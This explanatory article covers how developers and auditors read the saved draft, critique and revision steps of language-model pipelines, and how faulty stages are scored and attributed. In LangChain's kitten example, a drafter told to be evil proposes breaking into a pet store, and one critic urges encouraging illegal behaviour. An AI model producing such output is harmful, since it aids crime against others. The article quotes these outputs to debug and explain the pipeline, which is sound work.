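# Inspecting the draft, critique and revision steps of a language-model pipeline for debugging and audit

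## What is a draft, critique and revision pipeline, and what does its trace contain?

A draft, critique and revision pipeline is a program that answers a question by running a language model several times in a row. One run drafts an answer, the next criticises it, and another revises it. The person who asked usually sees only the revised answer, but a developer can save the earlier texts and read afterwards how the answer changed.

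Developers read these saved texts mainly to find out where a bad answer came from. Outside reviewers may also want them as evidence of how a system behaves. Both groups can easily misread them, because a critique can be wrong, and a model can rewrite an answer without acting on the critique.

### Model calls, prompts and chains

A large language model takes in text and generates more text that plausibly follows it. Each run, from input to finished output, is a model call, and the input is the prompt. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) describes two common patterns for prompts. A zero-shot prompt just states the task, such as translating a sentence into French. A few-shot prompt includes examples of the desired inputs and outputs, so that the model continues the pattern. Developers usually write a prompt as a template with gaps, which the program fills at run time with the user's question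 or text from an earlier call.

A model call ordinarily has no access to earlier calls, so the program has to paste the first call's output into the second prompt if the second call is to use it. Wu and colleagues call this chaining, or "breaking up complex tasks into smaller steps", where each step is a separate run of the model and uses the results of earlier steps. In their opening example, someone wants to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly paragraph with useful advice. A single call produced a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems in the feedback. With a chain, one call split the feedback into separate problems, another brainstormed suggestions for each problem, and a last call composed the paragraph. The researchers judged the chain's result noticeably better, although the model was the same.

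Each call in a chain is a stage, with its own input and output. A draft, critique and revision pipeline is a chain in which the later stages work on the answer itself. Let x stand for the question, y0 for the draft, c for the critique and y1 for the revision. The program then runs three stages:

- y0 = draft(x)
- c = critique(x, y0)
- y1 = revise(x, y0, c)

The critic writes c, and the reviser writes y1. Both may be the same model as the drafter, given different prompts. Some pipelines repeat the critique and revision steps, so that c1 is the critique of y0 and is used to write y1, c2 is the critique of y1 and is used to write y2, and so on.

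The reviser receives the input x and the draft y0 as well as the critique c, so it can improve the answer by attempting the question again, even if the critique contributes nothing. It can also return a revision y1 identical to y0, or make a change not suggested in the critique.

A trace is the saved inputs, outputs and settings of every stage of one run. The inputs are the complete prompts, after the program has filled in the templates. The settings include the model version and the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of each word is. Many programs save less than this.

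### Where the loop came from

Chaining came first, in a paper that Wu and her co-authors circulated in 2021. They took the idea partly from crowdsourcing, where organisers had long split large jobs into small tasks for many workers. One of the workflows they cite, Find-Fix-Verify, had already divided text editing in this way.

Critique and revision became prominent with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used them to train a model. Anthropic sampled responses from an initial model, had the model write critiques and revisions of its own responses under a list of written principles, and then trained the original model further on the revised responses. The loop in this method produces training data. People who later use the trained model get an answer without any critique stage necessarily running at that moment. (Anthropic also compared revisions that followed a critique with revisions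 that did not.)

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) applies the loop each time the model answers a prompt, with no further training. One model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it, for several rounds if necessary. This is the form that matters for reading traces, because every answer has its own draft and critique.

### A trace about stealing kittens

LangChain's *Constitutional chain* contains a small trace that shows most of what can go wrong. LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models, and its ConstitutionalChain component adapts Anthropic's critique and revision steps for use on live questions.

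The example's drafter is deliberately bad, with a prompt template that instructs the model to be evil. The user's question x is how to steal kittens. The developer then attaches one or more principles. In this library, a principle consists of a critique request, describing what the critic should look for, and a revision request, describing what the reviser should do. In the longest run on the page, LangChain applies a principle about ethics and law, then one about the style of Master Yoda, the *Star Wars* character who speaks in inverted sentences. Every stage uses the same model at temperature zero.

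| Stage | The developer's request | The model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, y0 | "You are evil and must only give evil answers" | "Break into a pet store at night" and take as many kittens as possible |
| First critique, c1 | "The model should only talk about ethical and legal things" | The model "should not have suggested breaking into a pet store"; this is illegal and unethical. "Critique Needed." |
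| First revision, y1 | "Rewrite the model's output to be both ethical and legal" | Anyone hoping to adopt should "contact your local animal shelter or pet store" |
| Second critique, c2 | Find ways in which the answer "is not in the style of Master Yoda" | The answer "does not reflect the evil intent of the human's question" and ought to encourage "illegal and unethical behavior". "Critique Needed." |
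| Second revision, y2 | Rewrite it in Yoda's style, "using his teachings and wisdom" | "Steal kittens, illegal and wrong it is." Those seeking to adopt are told: "Local animal shelter or pet store, contact you must." |

The ethical round works as intended: the critic objects to the burglary, and the reviser replaces it with advice about adoption. In the Yoda round, the critic should comment on style but instead faults the answer for not encouraging a crime. The reviser changes the style anyway and keeps the advice harmless. If anything, y2 discourages crime more than y1, which did not mention stealing.

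LangChain printed this two-round run to the screen in verbose mode. A developer who wants the texts as data can turn on the `return_intermediate_steps` option. The program then returns the question, the final output, the initial output, and a list that pairs each critique with the revision that followed it. LangChain's example of this option uses only the ethical principle.

The published prompts offer a fairly mundane explanation for the Yoda round. LangChain's reference page *ConstitutionalChain* prints the default templates in full. The reviser's prompt contains the original input, the answer under review, the critique request and the critique, followed by a conditional instruction. If the critique identifies nothing worth changing, the reviser should ignore the revision request and reply "No revisions needed". Otherwise, it should rewrite the answer "based on the Revision Request", which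 follows at the end of the prompt. Under this wording, the critique determines whether to revise the answer, and the revision request determines how. The second critique ended with "Critique Needed" and the request was for Yoda's style, so a reviser following its instructions would rewrite the answer in that style.

The default prompts include four worked examples, one of which concerns Yoda and kittens. The answer under review in that example begins "Steal kittens, illegal and unethical it is, hmm" and continues with two sentences about adoption and the animal shelter. The final answer in the trace is the same except that it has "wrong" instead of "unethical" and omits "hmm". The reviser may therefore have done little more than copy the example, which would also explain why the revised answer mentions stealing when the earlier one did not.

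LangChain does not state which version of the prompts produced the run, but the match is probably not a coincidence. The current critic prompt requires every critique to end with a verdict on whether criticism is needed, and the critiques in the trace do. LangChain's *Chains*, an older reference page, prints earlier prompts that have neither the verdict nor the Yoda example. The run in LangChain's *Self-Critique Chain with Constitutional AI*, an older version of the documentation, has no verdicts either. It uses the same question and the same two principles, but its second critique sensibly notes that the answer lacks features such as inverted syntax, and the reviser's answer begins "Stealing kittens is not the path of wisdom".

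Both the sensible critique and the perverse one were followed by a harmless answer in something like Yoda's voice. The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test, because the prompts changed between the two runs and the model may have changed too. The model's training against harmful answers could also have made the reviser ignore c2. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to rerun the final stage with a different revision request, or without the worked example, and compare the new y2 with the original.

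The critic's error is harder to explain. Its template has a slot for the original input, but the returned steps do not show what the program put there. It could have been only the question about kittens, or the drafter's whole prompt, including the instruction to be evil. The whole prompt seems more likely, because the critique refers to "evil intent" and the word "evil" appears in neither the question nor the worked examples. If so, the critic was judging the answer partly against the instruction that the pipeline was supposed to counteract. A trace with the complete prompts would show which input the critic received.

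In one of two shorter runs on the page, LangChain replaces the evil drafter with a good one, whose draft already declines to help with stealing. The critique ends with "No critique needed", the space for the revision is empty, and the final output is the draft. The empty revision here means that the pipeline kept the first answer, not that a call failed, which matters when counting revisions.

In the other run, the drafter's prompt requires a one-word answer to whether the user should eat Oreos. The draft is "Yes". The critic, applying a principle about implications, criticizes the draft for not listing health risks or dietary restrictions, and the reviser writes two sentences about them. The revision follows the principle but breaks the one-word limit. Whether it is an improvement depends on which instruction should take priority, and a reader needs the drafter's prompt to notice the conflict.

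The critique request also affects how a critique should be read. One of LangChain's ready-made principles includes a request for "the strongest argument you could give" that the last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. A model given that request may produce an accusation even when the draft is fine. Someone who reads only the critique could mistake the accusation for a considered finding.

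### What replaced the class

LangChain deprecated its ConstitutionalChain class in version 0.2.13, advising developers to stop using it, and planned to remove it in version 1.0 of the main package. The newer reference, LangChain's *ConstitutionalChain* for the separate `langchain-classic` package, still lists the class, marked as deprecated. It also gives sample code for a replacement that uses LangGraph, a related library for laying out an application as a graph of connected steps.

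The loop has not changed much. The main difference is how the program reads the critic's output. The old class had to extract what it needed from free text. In the new version, described in LangChain's *Migrating from ConstitutionalChain*, the critic fills in two fields: a true-or-false judgement on whether the answer needs a critique, and the critique itself. If the judgement is false, the code skips the reviser and records an empty revision. The program can also output each step as it finishes, so a developer can watch a run and intervene before it ends.

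A tidier format does not make the critic more accurate. In LangChain's own demonstration, the question is the meaning of life, to be answered in ten words or fewer. The draft reads, "Finding purpose, connection, and joy in our experiences and relationships." The critic rejects this for exceeding the limit and proposes "To seek purpose and joy in life." But the draft has exactly ten words, so this is a false rejection, meaning that the critic turned down an answer that was right, at least on the only ground the critic gave. The reviser then returned the critic's suggestion word for word, so here, unlike in the Yoda round, a critique based on a miscount plainly shaped the final answer.

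The sample code also has a weakness. The reviser's prompt still tells it to reply "No revisions needed" when the critique identifies nothing worth changing, but the program stores whatever the reviser returns as the new answer. If the critic marks a good draft as needing criticism and the reviser gives that reply, the user would receive the words "No revisions needed" instead of an answer. From the final output alone, this would look like a model failure, but the saved steps would quickly show that the draft was sound and the program overwrote it.

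### Written steps and unwritten computation

The texts in these examples pass between stages. The program copies the draft into the critic's prompt and the critique into the reviser's. A developer who has the complete prompts can confirm that the reviser was given a particular critique, but this doesn't show that the reviser used it.

A model may also write out reasoning within a single call before it answers. For example, a critic might work through a calculation over several paragraphs and end with a one-line judgement, and the program might pass on only that line. Many recent models routinely write such reasoning, and some providers return only a summary of it or withhold it. A model can also draft, criticise and revise inside one call, in which case the pipeline has a single stage. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's output.

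An ordinary trace records the text a language model wrote, but not the computation that produced it. The model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by performing a very large number of arithmetic operations on its input and its learned parameters. When the Yoda critic began to write about evil intent, some computation made those words more probable than a remark about syntax. Investigating that computation requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model over the internet generally do not have.

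When a trace contains a flawed draft, an accurate critique and a corrected revision, it shows that the program put certain texts into a prompt and the model returned a better text. A developer may conclude that the model noticed its mistake and fixed it, but the trace does not establish that.

### Debugging and auditing

Debugging is the builder's search for a fault. The builder has the code and the prompt templates, can usually rerun the pipeline, and can test a suspicion with little effort. Participants in the user study by Wu and colleagues debugged by testing parts of a chain in isolation, as programmers test separate parts of a program. A builder faced with the Yoda critique could check what fills the placeholder in the critic's prompt, remove the instruction to be evil, and rerun the stage. If the critic then comments on syntax, the builder has a working fix, even if no one fully understands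 the original error.

In an audit, someone other than the system's builder checks how it behaved. The auditor may be a regulator, a customer or a reviewer from another part of the company, and may be unable to run the pipeline. An auditor might ask whether the pipeline applied the principles its operator claims to apply, or whether a text recommending illegal behaviour could have reached a user. A system is auditable to the extent that an auditor can check, from the records, what it did and why.

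Saved steps that are enough for a builder may not be enough for an auditor. The object that LangChain's option returns omits the revision request, the complete prompts, the model version and the temperature. The builder of the kitten pipeline can find these in the source code. An auditor who received only the returned texts from the Yoda round would see that the critique called for a crime and the revision did not follow it, but could not tell whether a safeguard had worked or the revision step had been given a different instruction.

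## How does scoring each stage show a developer where an answer went wrong?

When a pipeline gives a wrong answer, the answer rarely shows which stage to fix. Suppose the right choice in a multiple-choice question is B and the pipeline answers D. The drafter may have chosen D and the critic approved it. Or the drafter may have chosen B, and the reviser switched to D after a mistaken critique. Or the draft may have been wrong and the critic explained the error correctly, but the reviser still answered D. The developer would need to work on a different stage in each case.

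A developer who has a trace and knows the right answer can mark each stage's answer as right or wrong. The marks show which stage replaced a right answer with a wrong one, or that no stage produced the right answer.

### Scoring a three-stage pipeline

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes a simple version of this procedure. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic sees both answers and gives its own. Because the critic gives an answer as well as a judgement, it also acts as the reviser. The program publishes the critic's answer if there is one, and otherwise falls back on the executor's or the planner's.

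The scoring then takes three steps:

1. Compare each stage's answer with the known answer.
2. Look at each hand-over. If the answer goes from wrong to right, the later stage made a repair. If it goes from right to wrong, the later stage did damage, which Barrak calls harm.
3. If the final answer is wrong, work backwards to find the error's origin. If the executor was right and the critic wrong, the origin is the critic. Failing that, if the planner was right and the executor wrong, the origin is the executor. In all other cases it is the planner.

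Here is the rule applied to three runs in which the right answer is B:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | What the later stages did | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Left the wrong answer alone | Planner |
| B | D | D | Executor did damage; critic left it | Executor |
| A | B | D | Executor made a repair; critic did damage | Critic |

In the last run, the planner made the first mistake, but the executor fixed it. The critic then introduced a new mistake, so the developer should look at the critic first.

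A single label can still leave out errors made by later stages. If the planner, executor and critic answer A, C and D, the rule assigns the error to the planner because no stage had the right answer. But the executor and the critic each made a miscorrection, replacing one wrong answer with another. The label would be the same if they had both repeated the planner's answer, so a developer can only tell the two problems apart by keeping the answers as well as the label.

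### What the scores showed

Barrak ran the pipeline on 673 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. PythonIO has 127 questions about programming, LogiQA has 283 about formal logic, and AGIEval has 263 taken from standardised exams. Barrak tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations, three of which used the same model for every stage.

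Planners' error rates varied a lot. On AGIEval, Gemini's first answer was wrong in 7% of runs, Claude's in 13% and GPT-4o's in 40%. In the same order, the figures were 1%, 4% and 11% on PythonIO, and 15%, 22% and 29% on LogiQA.

The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts at each stage for AGIEval. Eight combinations on 263 questions make 2,104 runs, and the planner was wrong in 377 of them. Executors corrected 101 of these answers and made 11 right ones wrong. Critics then corrected 78 answers and made 19 right ones wrong. That leaves 228 wrong final answers, which matches the reported accuracies. Of these errors, the critic introduced 19, the executor at most 11, and the planner at least 198, or 87%.

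Barrak concludes that the planner matters most. These counts support that conclusion for AGIEval, but they partly reflect the scoring rule, which always attributes an error to the planner if no later stage repairs it, even if a competent critic should have caught it. A developer who finds 198 planner errors could switch to a better planner, but could also investigate why the two later stages missed so many of them.

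The same records give repair and damage rates for each model in each later role:

| Model | Role | Repair, % of runs | Damage, % of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Executor | 10.01 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 3.04 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20 | 0.89 |

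Barrak presents these rates as aggregated across all experiments, but they match only the AGIEval counts. Claude's 10.01%, for instance, is 79 repairs in 789 runs. Barrak infers from the rates that Claude is an excellent executor and Gemini a weak corrector, and recommends using Gemini to plan, Claude to execute and GPT-4o to criticise.

The rates are shares of all runs, but an executor can only repair an answer that is already wrong. Claude often worked after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while Gemini only followed Claude or itself. If each planner made about the same number of errors in every combination, Claude received roughly 161 wrong answers as executor and repaired about half of them. Gemini received about 74 and repaired 14%, and GPT-4o received about 142 and repaired 8%. Claude still has by far the highest repair rate, but Gemini now ranks above GPT-4o. Even this comparison isn't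 quite fair to Gemini, because in two of its three executor positions the wrong answers it had to repair were its own.

To compare models, a developer should therefore divide each model's repairs by the number of wrong answers it received, and its damage by the number of right ones. Giving every model the same saved drafts would be even better.

### Did keeping records make the pipeline more accurate?

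Barrak's main claim concerns the accuracy of two pipelines, a "simple" one in which each stage just passes its answer on and an "accountable" one that tracks errors. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61.42% in the simple pipeline to 97.64% in the accountable one. With GPT-4o in all three, accuracy on AGIEval rose by almost 20 points. Most of the other 22 comparisons showed smaller gains, and five showed losses of at most 2.28 points.

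Saving a model's output does not change what the next model reads, so record-keeping alone cannot explain why a pipeline improved. Something else must have differed between the two versions. Barrak describes the accountable runs in one place as the same pipelines with recording added, but says elsewhere that the accountable version also checks each stage's output and passes it on in a consistent format. If the second description is right, the comparison changes both the recording and the hand-over between stages, and the new hand-over could affect the answers.

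Even the hand-over can't explain most of the largest gain. Claude got 53.54% of the PythonIO questions right when it answered alone in one call, and 96.06% right as planner in the accountable pipelines, where the planner answers before any hand-over. The later stages can account for only a point or two of the improvement. A different first-stage prompt or a different method of extracting the chosen letter from the response seems a more likely cause. The model may also have changed, since Barrak names Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the description of the design but Claude Sonnet 4 in the results.

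The LogiQA results fit this explanation. Claude scored about as well alone (79.51%) as it did as planner (77.97%), and the all-Claude pipeline did no better with the accountable version. To test whether the hand-over format helps, a developer would have to record both versions with the same prompts and models, changing only the format.

None of the pipelines beat Gemini working alone by much more than a point on any benchmark, whichever of Barrak's two figures for one LogiQA pipeline (82.28% and 85.51%) is used. They also cost more and took longer than a single call. The stage scores still help with diagnosis, because they show a developer that the 36-point gain began in the first stage.

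### Right answers and wrong reasons

Stage scoring needs a known answer, which is rarely available for a live question. Barrak suggests substitutes, such as unit tests for code or a second model as verifier. Without any of these, failure attribution (identifying the stage responsible for a wrong result) depends on someone reading and judging the trace.

Comparing a stage's answer with a known answer also checks very little of what the stage wrote, only one letter in Barrak's study. If a planner misreads the question but happens to choose the correct answer, B, the rule counts the stage as right. With five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. Suppose the executor then corrects the misreading but makes a mistake in the last line and chooses D. The rule counts this as damage and treats the executor as the origin of the error, although its reasoning was better than the planner's.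 A lucky guess can also count as a repair. Developers should therefore read a sample of the runs that score well, along with the failures.

In a draft, critique and revision pipeline, a developer can score the draft and the revision, but cannot score the critique the same way, because it is not an answer. If the draft and revision are both wrong, their scores do not show whether the critic missed the fault or the reviser mishandled a good critique, so someone has to read the critique.

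Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, did this by hand for the critique and revision loop they had designed. They took 70 runs on two tasks, making programs faster and solving mathematics word problems. In half of the runs the loop had improved the answer, and in the other half it had failed to. The researchers sorted the failures by cause:

- In 33% the critique put the error in the wrong place.
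- In 61% the critique proposed an unsuitable fix.
- In 6%, or about two runs, the reviser mishandled a good critique.

This evidence suggests that a developer would do best to work on the critic. However, a successful revision does not prove that the critique was accurate. In 61% of the successful runs, an accurate critique preceded a precise fix, but in another 33% the reviser corrected the answer even though the critique was partly wrong. Because the researchers picked equal numbers of successes and failures, their figures show how failures break down but not how often they happen. The sample is also small and comes from models of 2022 and 2023.

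The mathematics task also had a simpler problem. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of instances, though only about 75% of its first answers were right. If both figures cover the same problems, the critique step approved at least three quarters of the wrong drafts. Those errors can hardly be blamed on the revision step, because the critique hadn't flagged them.

### Scoring stages that do not give answers

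Many pipelines have stages that extract facts, search documents or summarise, and a summary can't be checked against a correct answer letter. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead scored the facts a stage passes on. They studied assistants that keep notes on earlier conversations, including any pictures the user has shared. One stage writes the notes, the next updates them, another retrieves those that seem relevant to a question, and the last answers it.

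In this scheme, a stage is faulty if its input contains a fact needed for the answer and its output does not. The answering stage is faulty if it receives all the facts and still gets the answer wrong. The error originated in the earliest faulty stage. In the researchers' example, the assistant writes a note that labels a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. The user later asks for the frangipani photographs, and the assistant returns the wallflower and cites the note. The answering stage used its evidence correctly, and the error originated in the stage that wrote the note.

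The team applied the scheme to an assistant that had answered 467 of 1,711 test questions wrongly. They replaced the output of each stage with a correct version, reran the remaining stages and checked whether the final answer was correct. This let them trace 394 of the failures to a stage, but not the other 73. Of the 394, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating, so 62% began before the model tried to answer.

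Jiang and colleagues also planted errors to see how they affected later stages. When they changed a fact in a note to a plausible but wrong value, 45% of the affected questions got wrong answers. When they reordered the sentences in the same notes, only 2% did. The answering stage quoted the altered note in 97% of the cases that went wrong, so a developer who checks only whether the final answer matches its cited evidence would miss most of these errors.

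The study also shows why a test set should include right answers. The researchers let the model look for faults in its own records and repair them, without telling it which answers were wrong. It corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong. A test set of only known failures would have missed those 44 new errors.

### Faults in what a stage can see

A stage can follow its instructions exactly and still omit information needed for the answer. Suppose a theatre ticket costs £12, a programme costs a third as much, and the problem is to find the price of two tickets and one programme. The first stage, instructed to list the numerical quantities and the question, might write "12, one third, 2, 1; find the total cost". If the next stage receives only this list, it cannot determine what the third is a third of.

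Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy pipelines lose in this way. They ran each pipeline in two versions with the same model, the same instructions for every stage and the same limit on output length. In the strict version, every stage after the first saw only the output of the stage before it. In the full version, the program also pasted the original problem at the top of each stage's input. The researchers call the difference the decomposition tax:

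tax = accuracy of the full version − accuracy of the strict version

They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. Google's gemma-3-12B had the largest tax in their main tests, at 40.5 points. In a four-stage pipeline, it solved 15.0% of the MATH-500 problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the full one. Of the 20 models that ran the same four-stage design, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

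Pasting in the problem also makes the prompt longer, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers ran a placebo on GSM-Hard with three models. They pasted in a copy of the problem with the same layout and word count, but with blanks in place of all its words or all but one. The copy added at least 60% as many tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads) as the real problem did. Accuracy fell by between half a point and one point for all three models, so on GSM-Hard the models needed the content of the problem. The researchers did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where the largest tax occurred, or test how the strict version would perform with the same extra computation spent in some other way.

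Bu and colleagues found two ways to reduce the loss. The first is to instruct the stage that writes the list to include the quantities and "every relationship stated between them". This change cut gemma-3-12B's tax in a three-stage pipeline from 36.5 points to 7.0. On MATH-500, it lowered the tax for all nine models they tried.

The other way is to show the problem again to a later stage. The researchers built a pipeline that lost information at one known hand-over, then let a single stage see the problem again. Showing it to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models on both benchmarks. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-showing the problem to the later stage recovered 23.5 points, while re-showing it to the earlier stage lost another 2.5. The earlier stage still passes on a condensed list, however well it understands the problem, so a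 fix there doesn't necessarily help the stages that inherit from it.

On average, the repaired pipelines still scored 7 points below a single call to the same model, and gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call. The study, a preprint under review, covers models of up to 24 billion parameters, and its evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics. The researchers could measure only one other task cleanly. They tested two models on it, and the loss was smaller in all four comparisons. They also tried to predict from the prompts alone which stage would lose the most, but the prediction failed on held-out pipelines, and they now recommend measuring one stage at a time.

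In a trace that holds only outputs, it is easy to blame the wrong stage for this kind of fault, because the list looks tidy and the first thing that looks like an error is the next stage's equation. The developer has to read the second stage's complete prompt to see that it never received the problem. In a draft, critique and revision pipeline, the developer can likewise check whether the user's question appears in the filled-in prompts of the critic and the reviser. Under the scheme of Jiang and colleagues, the list-writing stage would count as faulty, because the relationship was in its input and is missing from its output. However, that stage followed its prompt, so the developer has to change the prompt.

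### What people do when they can edit the steps

Wu and colleagues warned in 2022 that a chain of model calls could lose information between steps. In their example, the call that wrote the friendly paragraph never received the original feedback on the presentation. They did not measure the effect on accuracy. Their evidence came from a study of 20 people at a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists, who used a chain and could edit its intermediate texts.

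Each participant did one task twice with the same model, once using the chain and once using an ordinary box for a single prompt. The task was either rewriting the feedback or making English and French flashcards for a trip to Paris. With the single prompt, 51% of people's interactions were unchanged reruns in the hope of a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. In the chain, 77% of edits refined text the model had written, compared with 41% in the prompt box, where people more often threw the output away. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chain higher for transparency (5.4 against 3.8) and control (6.2 against 4.5). Two judges compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. One preferred the chain's result 85% of the time and the other 80%.

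Some participants used the steps for debugging, deleting unsuitable topics from an early list so that later steps would not build on them, but four weren't sure how changing one entry would affect the final result. The study measured how people worked, how they felt about it and which results the judges liked, but did not test whether anyone could find a planted fault. The judges' preference also can't be attributed to the editing alone, because the chain divided the task sensibly and the prompt box did not divide it at all.

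The later studies come closer to the missing measurement, because their researchers changed one thing at a time and counted right answers. Even so, a successful change at one stage does not prove that the stage was the only cause. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) puts the point in terms of a difference between two error rates:

Δj = error rate of the original pipeline − error rate after a change at stage j

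If the model's output varies from run to run, both rates have to be averages over repeated runs. A positive Δj means that this change reduces errors, but it does not show that stage j is the root cause, because changing one stage also changes what every later stage receives.

With the lossy list, for example, rewriting the first stage's instruction reduces the loss, and so does showing the problem to the next stage. A developer who tried only one of these fixes could blame whichever stage they changed. The replacement test on the note-keeping assistant has the same ambiguity. If a note is wrong, supplying correct evidence at the retrieval stage restores the answer, just as correcting the note would. A developer who tests retrieval first and stops there would fix the wrong stage, leaving the faulty note in the assistant's memory for the next question.

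## How well do people and models find the faulty step by reading a trace?

A developer cannot always score the stages against a known answer or rerun the pipeline with one stage changed. For example, a user may report a single bad answer, leaving the developer with only the trace of that run. Long traces take a long time to read, so researchers have also tried asking a language model to find the faulty step in a trace.

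Most of this research studies agents rather than pipelines with a fixed order of stages. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can search the web, run code or send messages and then choose its next step. A multi-agent system has several agents with different roles, often including an orchestrator that assigns work to the others and a verifier that checks their results much as a critic does. These runs can last dozens of steps, whereas a draft, critique and revision pipeline may have only three. The accuracy figures for agents therefore don't apply to such pipelines, although readers probably pick the wrong step for the same reasons in both.

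### Which step counts as the faulty one?

Failure attribution usually means identifying the component at fault, such as an agent or a stage, and the decisive step, the point in the run that determined the failure. Researchers define the decisive step in different ways, and the definition can change which component is blamed.

Suppose a pipeline is asked when a bridge opened. Every stage can see a web page that lists 1923 as the start of construction and 1932 as the opening. The drafter answers 1923. The critic is prompted to check every date against the page but approves the draft, and the reviser returns it unchanged.

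*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If the drafter had written 1932, the final answer would presumably have been right, so the drafter is at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and treats a mistake as recoverable while a later component is explicitly assigned to catch it. The drafter's mistake was recoverable until the critic approved it, so under this definition the critic is at fault.

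Both answers are reasonable, but they suggest different repairs. A developer who blames the drafter might instruct it to distinguish opening dates from construction dates. One who blames the critic might require it to quote the sentence that supports each date, which could also catch other date errors.

Inevitability is difficult to apply literally to text. The formal version in Chen and colleagues' paper is:

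t* = the earliest step t after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure

In the bridge example, the reviser could still have read the page and corrected the date. A language model can in principle write almost anything, so a strict reading would place the fault towards the end of nearly every run. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering each component's role. Here, checking dates was the critic's job, not the reviser's. A reader needs the prompts to judge how the designer divided the work.

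Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied a strict definition of the faulty step in a setting where they could compute it. Their agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and a run succeeded if the database ended in the right state. For each failed run, they looked for the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained such a change. In the rest, the task was still possible when the agent stopped, so by convention that point is labeled as the faulty step. A wrong draft in a pipeline is also recoverable, because a later stage can rewrite it until the program sends the answer to the user.

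A run can also contain several mistakes, none of which explains the failure alone. If a question asks for the bridge's opening year and length, and one step gets the year wrong and another gets the length wrong, correcting either step still leaves a wrong answer. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure the most. In this example, the two steps might tie.

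### How accurately can a model name the step?

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure attribution when the reader has the records that a developer would have. They ran three systems on web research questions and software engineering tasks, 380 runs in all, and kept the 220 that failed:

- 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task
- 91 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team
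- 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that edits code, where the "components" are functions such as planning and tool use

Experts labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. They first worked independently, then discussed the uncertain cases to reach a consensus. Their first-round agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Even with complete traces, then, experts sometimes chose different steps. When a model disagrees with the final label, it may have made the same choice as one of the experts.

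The most accurate method that relied on reading alone gave a language model simple tools to navigate the trace and open the inputs and outputs of individual steps as needed. The model also received the correct answer to the original task. Averaged over the three systems, it identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

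Naming the faulty component is easier than naming the faulty step, partly because one component can act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a prediction can be wrong about the step and still right about the agent. If an orchestrator wrote ten of a run's twenty messages, a developer who correctly blames the orchestrator still has ten messages to check. In a pipeline with one draft, one critique and one revision, naming the stage also identifies the step, but if the program repeats the loop, a stage can include several steps.

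Chen and colleagues also gave the model a working copy of each system. The model chose candidate steps by reading the trace, then reran the system from those steps to test whether each one mattered. This raised step accuracy only slightly, to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues report a 10% improvement, measured relative to the earlier score. The percentages for each system correspond to 73 correct runs out of 220, up from 67, and the number of correctly named components rose by only two. The reruns mostly tested one step at a time, so a more thorough search might do better.

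Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One runs. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came early, 19% when it came in the middle and 52% when it came late. A bad plan may look sensible until a search based on it fails much later, and by then the trace contains many problems that are easier to spot. The other two systems did not show this pattern.

The models in the comparison included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, all of which have newer successors.

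### Why are the outputs alone not enough?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the trace and repeated the test to find out which records the model relied on. Metadata here means the task instruction, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. Inputs are everything each component received at each step.

| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
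|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and metadata, with reruns | 67% | 33% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Complete records raised step accuracy from 17% with outputs alone to 30%, a far larger improvement than the reruns produced. The 76% in the paper's abstract is the relative size of this improvement. The inputs made more difference than the metadata.

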